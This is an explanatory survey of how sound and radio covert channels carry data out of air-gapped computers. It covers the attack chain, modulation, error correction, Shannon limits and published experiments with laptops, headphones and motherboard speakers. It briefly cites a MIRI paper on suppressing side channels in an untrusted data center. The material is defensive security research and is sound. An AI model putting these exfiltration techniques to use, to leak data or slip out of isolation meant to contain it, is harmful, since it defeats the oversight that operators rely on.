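# Sound and radio channels that carry data out of air-gapped computers, and what AI changes

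## What is an air gap, and what does it take to send data across one?

An air gap is the deliberate absence of any wired or wireless network link between one or more computers and less trusted networks such as the internet. Organisations use air gaps to keep attackers out and data in. In *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, Shirey (2007) defines an air gap as having no physical connection between the two systems, with data passing between them "only manually, under human control". Shirey's example is a person carrying a disk across a room from computer A to computer B.

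Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep classified networks behind air gaps. Operators of power stations and other industrial plants isolate their control systems because an intruder could damage machinery or hurt people. Stock exchanges, insurers and biomedical manufacturers use air gaps to protect financial records, trade secrets and personal data. In South Korea the practice is government policy. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) traces state-led "network separation" projects there back to 2008 and cites official reports that security incidents fell significantly after the rules came in. Those reports come partly from the government that ran the policy, so the claim needs some caution, but few security specialists would dispute that an attacker on the internet cannot connect to a machine that has no connection.

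The isolation is never complete in practice, because people have to bring in software updates and new files and take results out. Malicious software (malware) can come in with the updates and files, as it did when the Stuxnet worm reached an Iranian nuclear facility in 2010. Stuxnet was built for sabotage, which doesn't require sending data back out. An attacker who wants to steal data also has to get it off the infected machine, which has no network to send it over. Moving data out of a system against its owner's rules is called exfiltration, and the sound and radio signals described here are proposed ways to do it without a network.

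### Covert channels and side channels

The underlying idea is older than the research on air gaps. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on a shared computer and has to give it the private data it needs. The program could do its job correctly and also pass the data to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak generally leaves the customer no evidence. Lampson used the term "confinement problem" for the problem of constraining a program so that it cannot leak data.

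Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are obvious, such as writing the data into a file that the program's owner can read later, but others are odd. The program could encode a few bits in the bill it issues for its services. It could open and close a file in a pattern while a second program keeps testing whether the file is open. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine could read the message from the computer's speed. Lampson coined the term "covert channels" for paths like this last one, meaning "those not intended for information transfer at all".

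Two of the paper's remarks apply equally to loudspeakers and radio waves. First, other programs also slow the computer down and so add noise to the signal, but a suitable encoding can get the message through reliably as long as the sender's effect is not zero, though the data rate "may be very low, of course". Second, the operating system could force the program's visible behaviour into a pattern that the customer chooses, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk activity. Since that can take a lot of computing resources, Lampson suggested a less demanding option, which is to tolerate some leakage but limit its rate.

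Lampson's programs shared one computer. In a doctoral thesis, Carrara (2016) extended the idea to machines that are physically and electronically isolated from one another, with special attention to channels between machines whose hardware nobody has modified. Software on such a machine has to produce the signal using only the parts the computer already has, without a hidden transmitter soldered into the case.

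A side channel is something else: an unintended leak that an observer reads without the machine's cooperation. According to NIST's *side channel* entry, in the glossary of the US standards agency, the observer infers a secret from such things as a program's running time, its power consumption or its electromagnetic emanations. (An emanation is any sound, radio wave, light, heat or magnetic field that equipment gives off as it works; the US government studies and controls leaking ones under the name TEMPEST.)

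Sound can carry data through either a side channel or a covert channel. When a computer uses a secret key in RSA, a common encryption method, it works through the key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication for each 1. The extra work changes the power that the processor draws, which changes the faint noise that the electronics make. Park and colleagues describe how an eavesdropper can record that noise, pick out the separate operations and reconstruct the key. This is a side channel because the computer is only doing its normal work. Malware on the same computer would create a covert channel if it read the key from memory and played it through the loudspeaker as a string of very high tones, with one pitch for 0 and another for 1.

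A side channel leaks only secrets that happen to affect the emanation, and the eavesdropper has to work with whatever signal is available. A covert channel can carry anything the malware can read, and the sender can choose a clear signal and repeat it as often as necessary. But the attacker has to control the machine first, while a side channel requires no compromise, as Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*. Researchers in this field use terms loosely. Bagley and colleagues discuss both kinds of channel under the heading of "air-gap attacks", while Park and colleagues reserve that phrase for attacks in which malware sends the data.

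### The chain of attack

Every covert channel out of an air-gapped computer depends on the same sequence of events. A recent example is the attack that Guri (2025), in *SmartAttack*, proposed and tested, with a smartwatch as the receiver. Mordechai Guri works at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel and has published many of the channels in this literature. The steps are these:

1. The attacker gets malware onto the isolated computer, for instance through an infected USB stick, a tampered product or an insider.
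2. The malware selects data worth stealing. Because the channels are slow, this usually means something short, such as a password, an encryption key or a record of keystrokes.
3. The malware turns the data into bits and makes some part of the computer emit a signal that represents them. In Guri's case the loudspeaker plays sound at 18 kHz and above, too high for most adults to hear.
4. A receiver within range picks up the signal and converts it back into bits. Here it is the watch of an employee or visitor, on which the attacker has already installed a second piece of malware that uses the microphone.
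5. The receiver passes the data on to the attacker over an ordinary connection such as Wi-Fi or the mobile phone network.

Nearly all the experiments begin at step 3. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026), which signals by switching the power management of a computer's USB devices, assumes that the attacker has full administrator rights over the machine and leaves the original break-in out of scope. Park and colleagues' preconditions for any such attack include the presence of malware and a signal that nothing interferes with between transmitter and receiver. These assumptions are reasonable for measuring a channel, but a published bit rate then describes what happens after the attacker has overcome the air gap's main protection, often in favourable surroundings. It is not an estimate of how likely the whole chain is to succeed. The smartwatch attack, for example, requires the attacker to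 compromise the computer and the watch separately, and the wearer to sit in the right place.

These channels can therefore carry data out of an infected computer, but an attacker cannot use them to break into a clean one. Even if a clean computer's microphone picks up a coded tone, no program on it treats the sound as instructions. Some devices do run such a program. Guri mentions DolphinAttack, in which researchers gave inaudible spoken commands to voice assistants such as Siri, which are built to act on what their microphones receive. An isolated workstation would not normally run a voice assistant. Once malware is in place on both sides, some channels can also carry messages inward, such as new commands for that malware. WeLiveSecurity (2021), the research site of the security company ESET, allows for traffic in both directions in its working definition of malware for air-gapped networks.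 The definition requires only some "offline, covert communication mechanism" between the isolated system and the attacker, which could also be a USB stick that people carry back and forth.

A defender needs to break only one step of the chain to keep the data in. For example, keeping the malware off the computer prevents the leak even if the room's acoustics would let a signal through.

### What can act as a receiver

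The receiver may be a second computer. Offices that run both a secure network and an ordinary one often have a machine from each on the same desk. If the attacker has infected both machines, the one on the ordinary network can pick up the signal and send the data out over the internet.

A phone or a watch has the advantage of coming and going with its owner, who need not know about the attack. In Guri's comparison, the phone has better signal quality. A phone tends to lie still and has a better microphone and a faster processor, while a watch moves with the wrist, has a smaller battery, and sits against a body that absorbs part of the sound. The watch's advantage is that people wear it all day and seldom think of it as a recording device.

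The third possibility is dedicated equipment, typically a software-defined radio, which is a receiver that tunes and decodes in software and can therefore cover many frequencies. The attacker doesn't have to infect somebody's phone, but someone has to bring the radio close enough, and the distance required varies enormously. In the radio test by Choi and colleagues, the antenna was touching the USB cable, so the result shows that a signal exists but gives very little evidence about whether it could be intercepted from the next room. Another of their tests used essentially no electronic receiver. A person watched the charging indicator on an iPhone plugged into the computer and noted when it changed.

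### The units

A bit is a single 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, enough for one letter of plain English text. The bit rate is the number of bits sent per second, written bit/s. Choi and colleagues reached between 0.2 and 1 bit/s, depending on the receiver. A 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes to send at the higher rate and about 21 minutes at the lower one, so they present the method as a threat to short secrets and not to bulk data. Some papers give rates in bytes per second, which can be converted to bit/s by multiplying by eight.

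Frequency is the number of vibrations per second, measured in hertz (Hz). A kilohertz (kHz) is a thousand hertz and a megahertz (MHz) is a million. In sound, frequency corresponds to pitch. Textbooks put human hearing at 20 Hz to 20 kHz, but the upper limit drops with age, and most adults hear nothing above about 17 kHz. Ordinary speakers and microphones can often handle sound up to roughly 24 kHz. Most of the inaudible channels operate between about 17 and 24 kHz, a band called near-ultrasound. Sound is a pressure wave in air, which a microphone can detect. Radio waves also have frequencies, but they are electromagnetic, so detecting them takes an antenna. FM broadcasts are around 100 MHz.

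The decibel (dB) expresses the ratio between two powers on a logarithmic scale:

ratio in dB = 10 × log₁₀(P₁ / P₂)

A power ratio of 10 dB is a factor of ten, 20 dB a factor of a hundred, and 3 dB roughly a factor of two. The most important ratio for a covert channel is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal divided by the power of the background noise at the receiver. At 0 dB the two are equal. Guri models the received signal's strength as proportional to d^−β, where d is the distance and the exponent β depends on the surroundings. If β is 2, as for power that spreads freely in all directions, each doubling of the distance weakens the signal by 6 dB. A signal 20 dB above the noise at one metre is then only about 2 dB above it at eight metres.

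A weak signal causes errors. The bit error rate is the share of transmitted bits that the receiver gets wrong, and the worst case is 50%, which is no better than guessing. At an error rate of 1%, if errors occur at random, a 256-bit key arrives with two or three wrong bits on average and has only about an 8% chance of arriving intact. Even one wrong bit makes the key useless. Senders therefore repeat the message or add extra bits that let the receiver detect or correct errors, but these measures take time that could have been used to send more data. A bit rate therefore means little without the distance and error rate that go with it.

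### Sound and radio among other media

Researchers have tried nearly everything that a computer gives off. Heat is the slowest, at 1 to 8 bits an hour between neighbouring machines. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, magnetic fields reach up to 5 bit/s with a phone as the receiver, and fluctuations in mains current reach 10 or 1,000 bit/s with a sensor on the power line. Light can be much faster, but the receiver needs a line of sight. *xLED* (2017), a paper on signalling with the lights of network routers, gives up to 4,000 bit/s for a hard drive's indicator light. Sound mostly carries from a fraction of a bit to somewhat over a hundred bits per second, and radio from one to several hundred or more. Neither needs a line of sight, and most people already carry a suitable receiver for sound. These figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude. For the same radio channel, which uses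 the computer's USB data lines, *xLED* gives 4,800 bit/s and Choi and colleagues give 160 to 640.

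## How can sound carry data, and what limits the rate?

Computers exchanged data as sound long before anybody studied it as an attack. In the 1960s and 1970s, a user could connect a computer to the telephone network with an acoustic coupler, a cradle with two rubber cups that held an ordinary handset. A small loudspeaker in one cup played tones into the mouthpiece, while a microphone in the other picked up tones from the earpiece. The Bell System, which ran most of the American network, did not let customers wire their own equipment to its lines, and the coupler let them connect without doing so.

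The device that produced and decoded the tones was a modem, short for modulator-demodulator. It modulates a signal, for example by varying its pitch, to represent bits, and demodulates it at the other end to recover them. Bell's 103 standard, still common on home computers around 1980, ran at 300 bit/s. A near-ultrasonic link between two laptops works the same way, but sends higher-pitched tones through the air instead of over a telephone line.

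### One tone for 0, another for 1

The Bell 103 modem used frequency-shift keying, which represents 0 and 1 with different tones. The calling modem played 1,070 Hz for a 0 and 1,270 Hz for a 1. The answering modem used a higher pair of tones, so both could send at once.

Computers store the letter A as 01000001. If a low tone stands for 0 and a high tone for 1, the loudspeaker sends the letter by playing low, high, five lows and a high. At 50 milliseconds per tone, this takes 0.4 seconds, which is a rate of 20 bit/s. The receiver cuts its recording into slices of 50 milliseconds, measures the energy at each of the two pitches in every slice, and records the bit for the stronger one. Because it only has to compare two pitches, the method works well even with poor loudspeakers and in noisy rooms. At 20 bit/s, though, a 256-bit key takes about 13 seconds and a page of 2,000 characters takes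 more than 13 minutes.

A sender can go faster by shortening the tones or by making each tone carry more. With four pitches to choose from, one tone conveys two bits, and with sixteen it conveys four. Tabak, Lin and Singer (2021), in *High Data Rate Near-Ultrasonic Communication with Consumer Devices*, write this as

R = f_b × log₂ M

where R is the bit rate, f_b is the number of symbols (separate tones, here) per second, and M is the number of different symbols available. The example above has f_b = 20 and M = 2. Sixteen pitches at the same pace would give 80 bit/s. Symbols can also differ in loudness or in phase, meaning the point in its cycle at which the wave starts. The more symbols there are, the smaller the differences between them and the more easily noise turns one into another.

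### Finding the message and repairing it

A receiver that starts its first slice 25 milliseconds late will mix up neighbouring bits for the rest of the message. Senders therefore begin with a preamble, a fixed signal that is also stored in the receiver. The receiver slides its stored copy along the recording until the two match best, and that point marks the start. In *Indoor Airborne Ultrasonic Wireless Communication Using OFDM Methods*, Jiang and Wright (2017) used a tone that swept from 50 to 100 kHz in one millisecond. At 10 metres the recording was very noisy, but the matching step produced one clear peak. A known signal also shows how the room and equipment distort sound, so the receiver can undo some of that distortion in the data that follow.

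A checksum is a short number that the sender computes from the data and attaches to them. The receiver repeats the computation, and if the results differ, some bits are wrong. Tabak and colleagues added a 32-bit checksum to every 5,120 bits of data. A checksum doesn't show which bits are wrong. An ordinary modem can request retransmission of the block, but malware that can only transmit would never receive the request.

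Error correction adds enough redundancy for the receiver to repair the message by itself. The simplest code sends every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If one bit in a hundred arrives wrong at random, the vote is wrong only when at least two of the three copies are wrong, which happens about three times in ten thousand. This raises the chance of a 256-bit key arriving intact from 8% to about 93%. The key takes three times as long to send, but better codes achieve the same reliability with fewer extra bits.

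Spreading the signal over many frequencies also helps protect it from noise and echoes. A fan whining at the same pitch can drown out a single pure tone, and an echo that arrives half a cycle late can cancel it. A spread-spectrum sender replaces the tone with a rapid, random-looking pattern that covers a whole band. The receiver has the same pattern, so it can add up all the pieces that match, while noise, which doesn't match, largely averages out. Interference at one pitch then damages only a small part of each symbol. *Ultrasonic Communication Using Consumer Hardware* (Getreuer, Gnegy and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, which Google built so that phones could detect that they were in the same room. It uses a pattern of 127 steps between 18.5 and 20 kHz and carries 94.5 bit/s. In real rooms with echoes and people moving, it worked reliably at 2 metres and often at 10. Spreading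 the signal this way lowers the data rate, because the sender must transmit the whole pattern for each four-bit symbol.

### The theoretical limit

In 1948 the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon worked out how much data a noisy channel can carry at best. Engineers already had methods that "exchange bandwidth for signal-to-noise ratio", as Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, put it, and wanted a general theory. The result for a simple channel with random noise is the Shannon-Hartley formula:

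C = B × log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bit/s, the highest rate at which the receiver can in principle recover the data almost without error. B is the bandwidth, the width of the frequency band in hertz. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number, not in decibels. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, explains the formula intuitively. Bandwidth determines how quickly separate pulses can follow one another, and the signal-to-noise ratio determines how many levels of strength the receiver can distinguish in each pulse. The logarithm converts the number of levels into bits.

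Consumer devices have roughly 2,000 Hz of usable near-ultrasound, from 18 to 20 kHz. At 20 dB the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise. The capacity is then 2,000 × log₂(101), or 2,000 × 6.66, which is about 13,300 bit/s. Other noise conditions give these limits for the same band:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Signal power ÷ noise power | Capacity of 2,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 1,000 | 19,900 bit/s |
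| 20 dB | 100 | 13,300 bit/s |
| 10 dB | 10 | 6,900 bit/s |
| 0 dB | 1 | 2,000 bit/s |
| −10 dB | 0.1 | 275 bit/s |
| −20 dB | 0.01 | 29 bit/s |

Raising the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 to 30 dB takes ten times the signal power and raises the limit by only half, whereas doubling the bandwidth at the same ratio would double it. As Lampson had observed, noise slows the channel without stopping it. At the other end of the table, a signal with a hundredth of the noise's power can still carry a short password in a few seconds.

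The formula gives an upper bound but no method for reaching it. In this form, it also assumes that the channel's response and the noise level are the same across the whole band, which is rarely true of a laptop loudspeaker in an office.

### Why most links are so much slower

Most covert experiments with sound have reached only tens of bits per second. Ordinary near-ultrasonic links between consumer devices were just as slow, so attackers' tools don't explain the low rates. Tabak and colleagues list earlier systems that ran at 15 to 94.5 bit/s over 2 to 25 metres.

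Echoes account for much of the gap. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second, so reflections from walls and furniture arrive well after the direct sound. In an office with the devices 5 metres apart, the echoes could last 70 milliseconds, long enough for sound to travel about 24 metres. A radio wave travels that far in less than a ten-millionth of a second. If every tone has to outlast its echoes, the sender can fit in only about 14 tones a second, which gives 14 bit/s with two pitches and 28 bit/s with four. In the letter A example, echoes of each 50-millisecond tone would overlap the next tone. The receiver could still tell the tones apart, because the fading echoes are usually weaker than the new tone, but tones a tenth as long would blur together.

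Movement makes the faster methods less reliable. At 19 kHz the wavelength is only 1.8 centimetres, so moving a phone 9 millimetres towards the loudspeaker shifts the wave by half a cycle. That is enough to turn one symbol into its opposite in a system that relies on phase. A person walking past also changes the reflections. Frequency-shift keying is much less affected if its tones are a few hundred hertz apart, because movement at walking pace shifts a 19 kHz tone by only about 80 Hz.

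Audio hardware limits the highest usable frequency. Equipment that samples at the common rate of 44,100 times a second cannot represent frequencies above about 22 kHz, and many devices fade out before that. With the loudspeaker and microphone in *ChirpCast* (2015), tones stood out from the noise only up to 19.5 kHz. *SonicPACT* (2020), a project to measure the distance between phones for contact tracing, tested an iPhone 7 and an iPhone 8. Both responded much more weakly above 20 kHz, and the iPhone 8's response had already dropped considerably above 19 kHz, so the project chose a signal around 18.5 kHz that was only 500 Hz wide. Hardware also responds unevenly within the usable band, which smears the symbols much as echoes do.

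Human hearing sets the lower limit of the band for covert sound, but that limit varies with the listener's age. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2021), in *Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups*, tested 162 people with healthy hearing. Participants heard an 18 kHz tone in 78% of ears at ages 21 to 30, 20% at 31 to 40, and between 2 and 3% at 41 to 60. The youngest group heard even a 20 kHz tone in just over half their ears. Participants wore headphones for the test, so they might well miss a faint tone from across a room. Tabak and colleagues could not hear their own laptop at full volume. Still, a young person with good hearing could notice a transmission at 18 kHz.

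The output is also quiet. At full volume, that laptop produced about 64 dB at a distance of 20 centimetres, against background noise of about 49 dB. (These are sound levels relative to a fixed reference pressure, not signal-to-noise ratios.) If the sound spreads freely, it is another 28 dB weaker at a receiver 5 metres away, which puts it below the noise. The link still worked at that distance, presumably because much of the noise was at lower pitches, which a receiver can filter out.

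Absorption by air weakens the signal much less than spreading does. *Weather conditions determine attenuation and speed of sound* (Goerlitz, 2018), a study written for people who record bats, reports a loss of about 0.5 dB per metre at 20 kHz, and no more than 0.9 dB per metre in any weather. Over 5 metres, the typical loss is 2.5 dB. Solid obstacles, such as pockets, bags and the body of a person wearing a watch, weaken the sound more than air does. Walls reflect most of the energy at these frequencies, according to Getreuer and colleagues, so a near-ultrasonic signal tends to stay in its room, where the reflected sound adds to the echoes.

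Some of the slowness comes from the choice of method rather than from physics. None of the earlier systems that Tabak and colleagues list had an equaliser, a filter that learns the echoes of a particular room and subtracts them. Underwater modems have used equalisers for years because sound in the sea suffers from the same problems. Tabak and colleagues adapted one for two ordinary laptops, to let them exchange PINs, and reached 4,000 bit/s in conference rooms using the band from 18 to 20 kHz. The receiver used 30% of the symbols for training, which leaves at most 2,800 bit/s for new data, and the tests covered slow movement around the laptops but not vigorous movement. Tabak and colleagues also extrapolate that 20,000 bit/s would be possible at half a metre, where the signal-to-noise ratio after equalisation was 28 dB. This is optimistic, because the Shannon-Hartley formula allows only about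 18,600 bit/s for 2,000 Hz at 28 dB. Even so, the experiment shows that unmodified computers can exceed tens of bits per second by a factor of a hundred or more when they stay still and the software is good enough.

### Range, rate and inaudibility

Range, data rate and inaudibility trade off against one another. Suppose a near-ultrasonic signal is 20 dB above the noise at 1 metre, where the rate limit is 13,300 bit/s. At 8 metres it has lost 18 dB to spreading and 3.5 dB to absorption, so the limit falls to about 1,500 bit/s. If the sender also turns the volume down by 10 dB so that fewer people notice, the limit falls to around 200 bit/s. Practical systems reach only a fraction of these rates. More background noise also lowers the limit, so defenders sometimes add it deliberately.

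In the laptop measurements, errors increased with distance and decreased with volume. When one laptop transmitted at 65% volume, its messages arrived without detected errors at 2 metres, but 8% of the bits were wrong at 3 metres and 10% at 5 metres. At full volume, its messages arrived without detected errors at 5 metres. When the other laptop transmitted, with loudspeakers on its underside, 1% of the bits were wrong at 5 metres even at full volume. For the worst cases, Tabak and colleagues mention repeating each bit five to ten times, which would reduce the rate from 4,000 bit/s to between 400 and 800 bit/s.

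Sound can carry data much faster if it doesn't have to be inaudible, because it can then use the rest of the band. The range from 1 to 17 kHz has 16,000 Hz of bandwidth, eight times as much as the range from 18 to 20 kHz, and loudspeakers produce stronger output there. Carrara measured hundreds of bits per second when people in the room were not supposed to notice the signal, and thousands when nobody was around to hear it.

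### Purpose-built ultrasonic transducers

Sound above 20 kHz is inaudible and offers more bandwidth, but using it takes different hardware. A transducer, such as a loudspeaker or microphone, converts an electrical signal into sound or back. Most transducers have a thin moving sheet, the diaphragm, and a heavy diaphragm cannot vibrate fast enough for high frequencies. For *URadio*, Yan, Xia and colleagues (2021) therefore made a diaphragm from a film of reduced graphene oxide 0.4 thousandths of a millimetre thick. It responded from 10 to 160 kHz. Jiang and Wright tested a commercial transducer, of a type originally designed to focus Polaroid cameras, and a laboratory prototype that worked at still higher frequencies. Both teams divided the band into many narrow channels and sent data on all of them at once.

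| Equipment | Frequencies used | Rate and distance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 18.5–20 kHz | 94.5 bit/s at 2 m | Getreuer and colleagues |
| Laptops | 18–20 kHz | 4 kbit/s at up to 5 m | Tabak and colleagues |
| Commercial ultrasonic transducer | 55–99 kHz | 180 kbit/s at 6 m, 45 kbit/s at 11 m | Jiang and Wright |
| Prototype transducer | 200–399 kHz | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m, 200 kbit/s at 1.2 m | Jiang and Wright |
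| Graphene oxide transducer | within 10–160 kHz | 360 kbit/s at 0.81 m | Yan and colleagues |

The prototype had 100 times the bandwidth of the laptops and sent data 200 times as fast. In water, sound can use even more bandwidth and reach even higher rates. *Mbps Experimental Acoustic Through-Tissue Communications* (2016), a paper on links to medical implants, reports 120 million bit/s over 1.9 centimetres, with a bandwidth of 20 million Hz.

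Range shrinks as the frequency rises, because air absorbs high frequencies much more strongly. According to Goerlitz, the loss is about 3 dB per metre at 80 kHz, and *Review of Ultrasonic Ranging Methods and Their Current Challenges* gives up to 7 dB per metre at 215 kHz. A signal at 215 kHz can therefore lose 35 dB to absorption alone over 5 metres. Devices that measure distance with ultrasound commonly use about 40 kHz as a compromise.

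The conditions in these experiments were also favorable. Jiang and Wright aligned their transducers with a laser in a laboratory free of ultrasonic noise, and drove the transmitter through an amplifier with a steady 200 volts across it. Their signal generator's limited memory restricted each test message to 90 milliseconds, so the 800 kbit/s rate applies to bursts of about 9,000 bytes. The prototype needed extra reference signals for longer messages, which reduced the rate to 720 kbit/s. Yan and colleagues assumed fixed positions and a clear line of sight. Software cannot make a laptop's loudspeaker behave like either team's transducers, so an attacker would have to get extra hardware into the room to reach these rates.

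## What have experiments with loudspeakers and microphones achieved?

Researchers who study covert channels mostly use equipment already found in offices rather than special transducers. They have sent data from laptops, desktop loudspeakers and the small speaker on a motherboard, and received it with laptops, headphones, phones and a watch. At frequencies that most adults cannot hear, their data rates range from 1.4 to just over 500 bit/s, and the longest range between computers is about 20 metres. Nobody reached the highest rate at the longest range, and some of the published error rates are based on a few dozen bits.

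### Between laptops

Later papers usually start from an experiment at FKIE, a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany. In *On covert acoustical mesh networks in air*, Hanspach and Goetz (2013) connected five Lenovo T400 laptops using only their built-in speakers and microphones. They adapted software that a research department of the German armed forces had developed for underwater communication, which depends on sound because radio waves hardly penetrate water. The signal hops between many narrow frequency bands, so the echoes in each one have time to fade before the sender uses it again.

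For the range test, the researchers placed two laptops facing each other in a corridor about 25 metres long and moved them further apart. Messages centred on 18.6 kHz still arrived at 19.7 metres, at about 20 bit/s and without bit errors. Faster settings were less successful beyond 5 metres. The corridor probably helped, because its walls keep the sound from spreading in all directions. A packet held at most 11 characters of text and took about six seconds to send, so the useful rate was slightly under two characters per second.

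Infected machines can also relay messages for one another, though each extra hop requires the attacker to infect another computer. Hanspach and Goetz placed the five laptops around a mixed office and laboratory area, each in direct line of sight of another. They also tried bouncing the signal off walls and doors, but only the direct paths worked. A message took 18 seconds to cross three hops. They propose using the relay with a keylogger, a program that records what somebody types, and passing its output from laptop to laptop until it reaches one with an internet connection. By Carrara's figures, a person typing 80 words a minute produces nearly seven characters a second, so the relay would fall behind during steady typing and catch up in the pauses.

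Many people in their twenties can hear 18.6 kHz. In a revised version of the paper, *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (2014), the two researchers raised the signal to about 21 kHz, and nobody present could hear it at the volume they used. The rate stayed at 20 bit/s, but the range dropped to 8.2 metres. They attributed this partly to the laptops' audio hardware, whose response declines steadily above 20 kHz. *Recent Developments in Covert Acoustical Communications* (2014), a conference paper by the same pair, presents another signal that is harder to notice and discusses how to detect and locate such transmissions.

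Five laptops of the same model are a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Brent Carrara and Carlisle Adams, at the University of Ottawa, tested more varied hardware. Carrara's thesis describes ten devices in a room of about 2 by 2.4 metres: six laptops from different makers, a desktop with a USB headset, two iPhones and an Android phone. All of them could handle tones up to 21 kHz, and the Windows machines up to 23 kHz. The distances were at most 1.5 metres, but the results mean that the channel doesn't depend on an unusual sound card.

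*On Acoustic Covert Channels Between Air-Gapped Systems* (Carrara and Adams, 2014) reports tests in two real offices, a closed room with one desk and an open-plan space with four. A MacBook Pro served as the isolated computer, and six Windows machines received the signal from 1.2 to 3.9 metres away. Carrara and Adams sent data on many narrow sub-channels at once and paused after each symbol to let the echoes fade. They reached 140 bit/s with at most 10% of the bits wrong using only the band from 20 to 20.5 kHz. When they used all frequencies from 18 kHz upwards, the rate exceeded 500 bit/s, with error rates of 10% in the closed office and 15% in the open one. A clock radio or a conversation in the room raised the errors only slightly.

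The range test used a single pair of machines, the MacBook and a Sony laptop. At 230 bit/s, fewer than 2% of the bits were wrong at 11 metres and about 20% at 15 metres. In the closed office, the error rate at almost the same bit rate reached 15% for some machines, although none was more than 2.4 metres away. The difference presumably comes from the hardware and position of each machine. An attacker who cannot choose the receiver should expect results closer to the office figures.

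Error rates can also leave out the worst failures. In the small laboratory, receivers often missed the start of a block of data and so never decoded it. At 240 bit/s they found only 63% of the blocks, and about 7% of the bits in those were wrong. At 44 bit/s they found 82% of the blocks, with 2.5% of the bits wrong. A sender with no return path would have to repeat every block, because it would get no report of which ones were missed.

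### Audible sound in an empty office

Carrara and Adams also tested an "overnight attack", in which the malware waits until everybody has gone home and then transmits audibly. The same office machines received 6,700 bit/s over the band from 500 Hz to 18 kHz, with an error rate of 15% or less on all but one computer, where it was 19%. Anyone who walks in would hear the transmission. The receiver also has to stay in the room overnight, so a second computer suits this method better than an employee's phone.

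Carrara estimates that error correction would reduce the 6,700 bit/s to 4,700, and the inaudible 140 bit/s to 112. These figures are calculated, and they are too optimistic if the errors fall at random. Carrara assumes that correcting a 10% error rate reduces the data rate by about 20%, and that correcting a 15% error rate reduces it by about 30%. This is true of Reed-Solomon codes, a standard kind of error correction, if the percentages refer to groups of bits, because these codes repair whole groups. But when 10% of single bits are wrong at random, more than half of all eight-bit groups contain an error.

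Shannon's theory gives a ceiling for any code. If a share p of the bits arrives flipped at random, and the receiver has only those bits to go on, the useful fraction of the rate is at most

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 10% errors the useful fraction is 53%, which leaves 74 of the 140 bit/s. At 15% it is 39%, which leaves 2,600 of the 6,700 bit/s. The true limits are probably somewhat higher, because the laboratory errors clustered on the higher-pitched sub-channels, and a code can exploit that. Carrara's practical conclusions still hold at these lower rates. The inaudible channel can carry keystrokes as somebody types them, since fast typing produces about 48 bit/s. The audible channel can just about carry recorded speech, which takes 2,400 bit/s with a coder built for very low rates.

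The estimates for documents need a larger correction. Carrara estimates that a page of plain text takes a third of a second, but assumes the page is 1.5 kilobits, which is fewer than 200 characters. The page sizes make sense only in kilobytes, so every time in the list should be eight times as long. A page of plain text would take 2.6 seconds, and a page of a Word document would take 26 seconds instead of 3.3.

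### Without a microphone or an external loudspeaker

Secure sites often ban microphones because they can pick up conversations. Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2018), in *MOSQUITO*, showed that a computer without a microphone can still receive data as sound. A simple loudspeaker can work as a microphone because sound moves its diaphragm and produces a weak electrical signal. Most PC audio chips let software change a headphone socket from an output to an input, so malware can record through whatever is plugged in.

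The trick doesn't work with a loudspeaker that has its own amplifier, as most PC loudspeakers do, because the amplifier passes signals in one direction only. Headphones and earbuds normally don't have one, so the finding matters mainly for computers whose users wear headphones. The sending computer can use any loudspeaker.

With two loudspeakers 3 metres apart, Guri and colleagues sent 166 bit/s with about 1% of the bits wrong. The test file was about a thousand bits long, so this means about ten wrong bits, and another run could easily have produced six or fifteen. Between 4 and 9 metres, they had to slow down to 10 bit/s to keep the errors at 1%. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of nine metres and its conclusion eight.) Each 46-bit frame carries 32 bits of data, so a 256-bit key needs eight frames and takes 37 seconds at the lower rate. According to Guri and colleagues, an earlier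 attempt by Lee and colleagues had reached only 10 centimetres between two loudspeakers at inaudible frequencies.

The evidence for a link with headphones at both ends is weaker. Guri and colleagues played a tone that swept through all frequencies, measured its strength at the receiver, and concluded that the link works up to about three metres. They give a theoretical capacity for this link but no measured bit rate. The paper's other capacity figures, such as 300 to 600 bit/s above 18 kHz, are also theoretical. They seem to apply to each 100 Hz slice of the band, since the researchers calculated the signal-to-noise ratio separately for each slice.

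In these tests, the signal was clearly weaker when the receiver was 30, 60 or 90 degrees off the loudspeaker's axis, and high frequencies weakened most. Carrara had found that angle made almost no difference, but in a room so small that strong reflections reached every device.

Some organisations ban external loudspeakers too. Many desktop computers still have a tiny speaker on the motherboard, which beeps to report faults when the machine starts. In *CASPER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2023) used this speaker to send data to a Samsung phone, with an 18 kHz tone for a 0 and a 19 kHz tone for a 1. The speaker plays one tone at a time at a fixed volume, so only the pitch can carry data. Because the pitch was up to 300 Hz off, the researchers set the two tones 1 kHz apart.

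The best-known figures for this channel, 20 bit/s and 1.5 metres, come from different settings. Choi and colleagues got error-free reception at 1.5 metres when each bit lasted 100 milliseconds, which is 10 bit/s. The 20 bit/s rate used 50-millisecond bits, which were not reliable at that distance. The messages they show are very short: the word "covert" in Morse code, received at 50 centimetres, and the five bits 11001. Those five bits took 450 milliseconds to send, including the start and end signals and an error-checking bit, so the actual data rate was about 11 bit/s. The experiment shows that a computer that looks silent from the outside can produce near-ultrasound, but it is too small to establish how often the data would arrive intact.

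### A phone's gyroscope as the receiver

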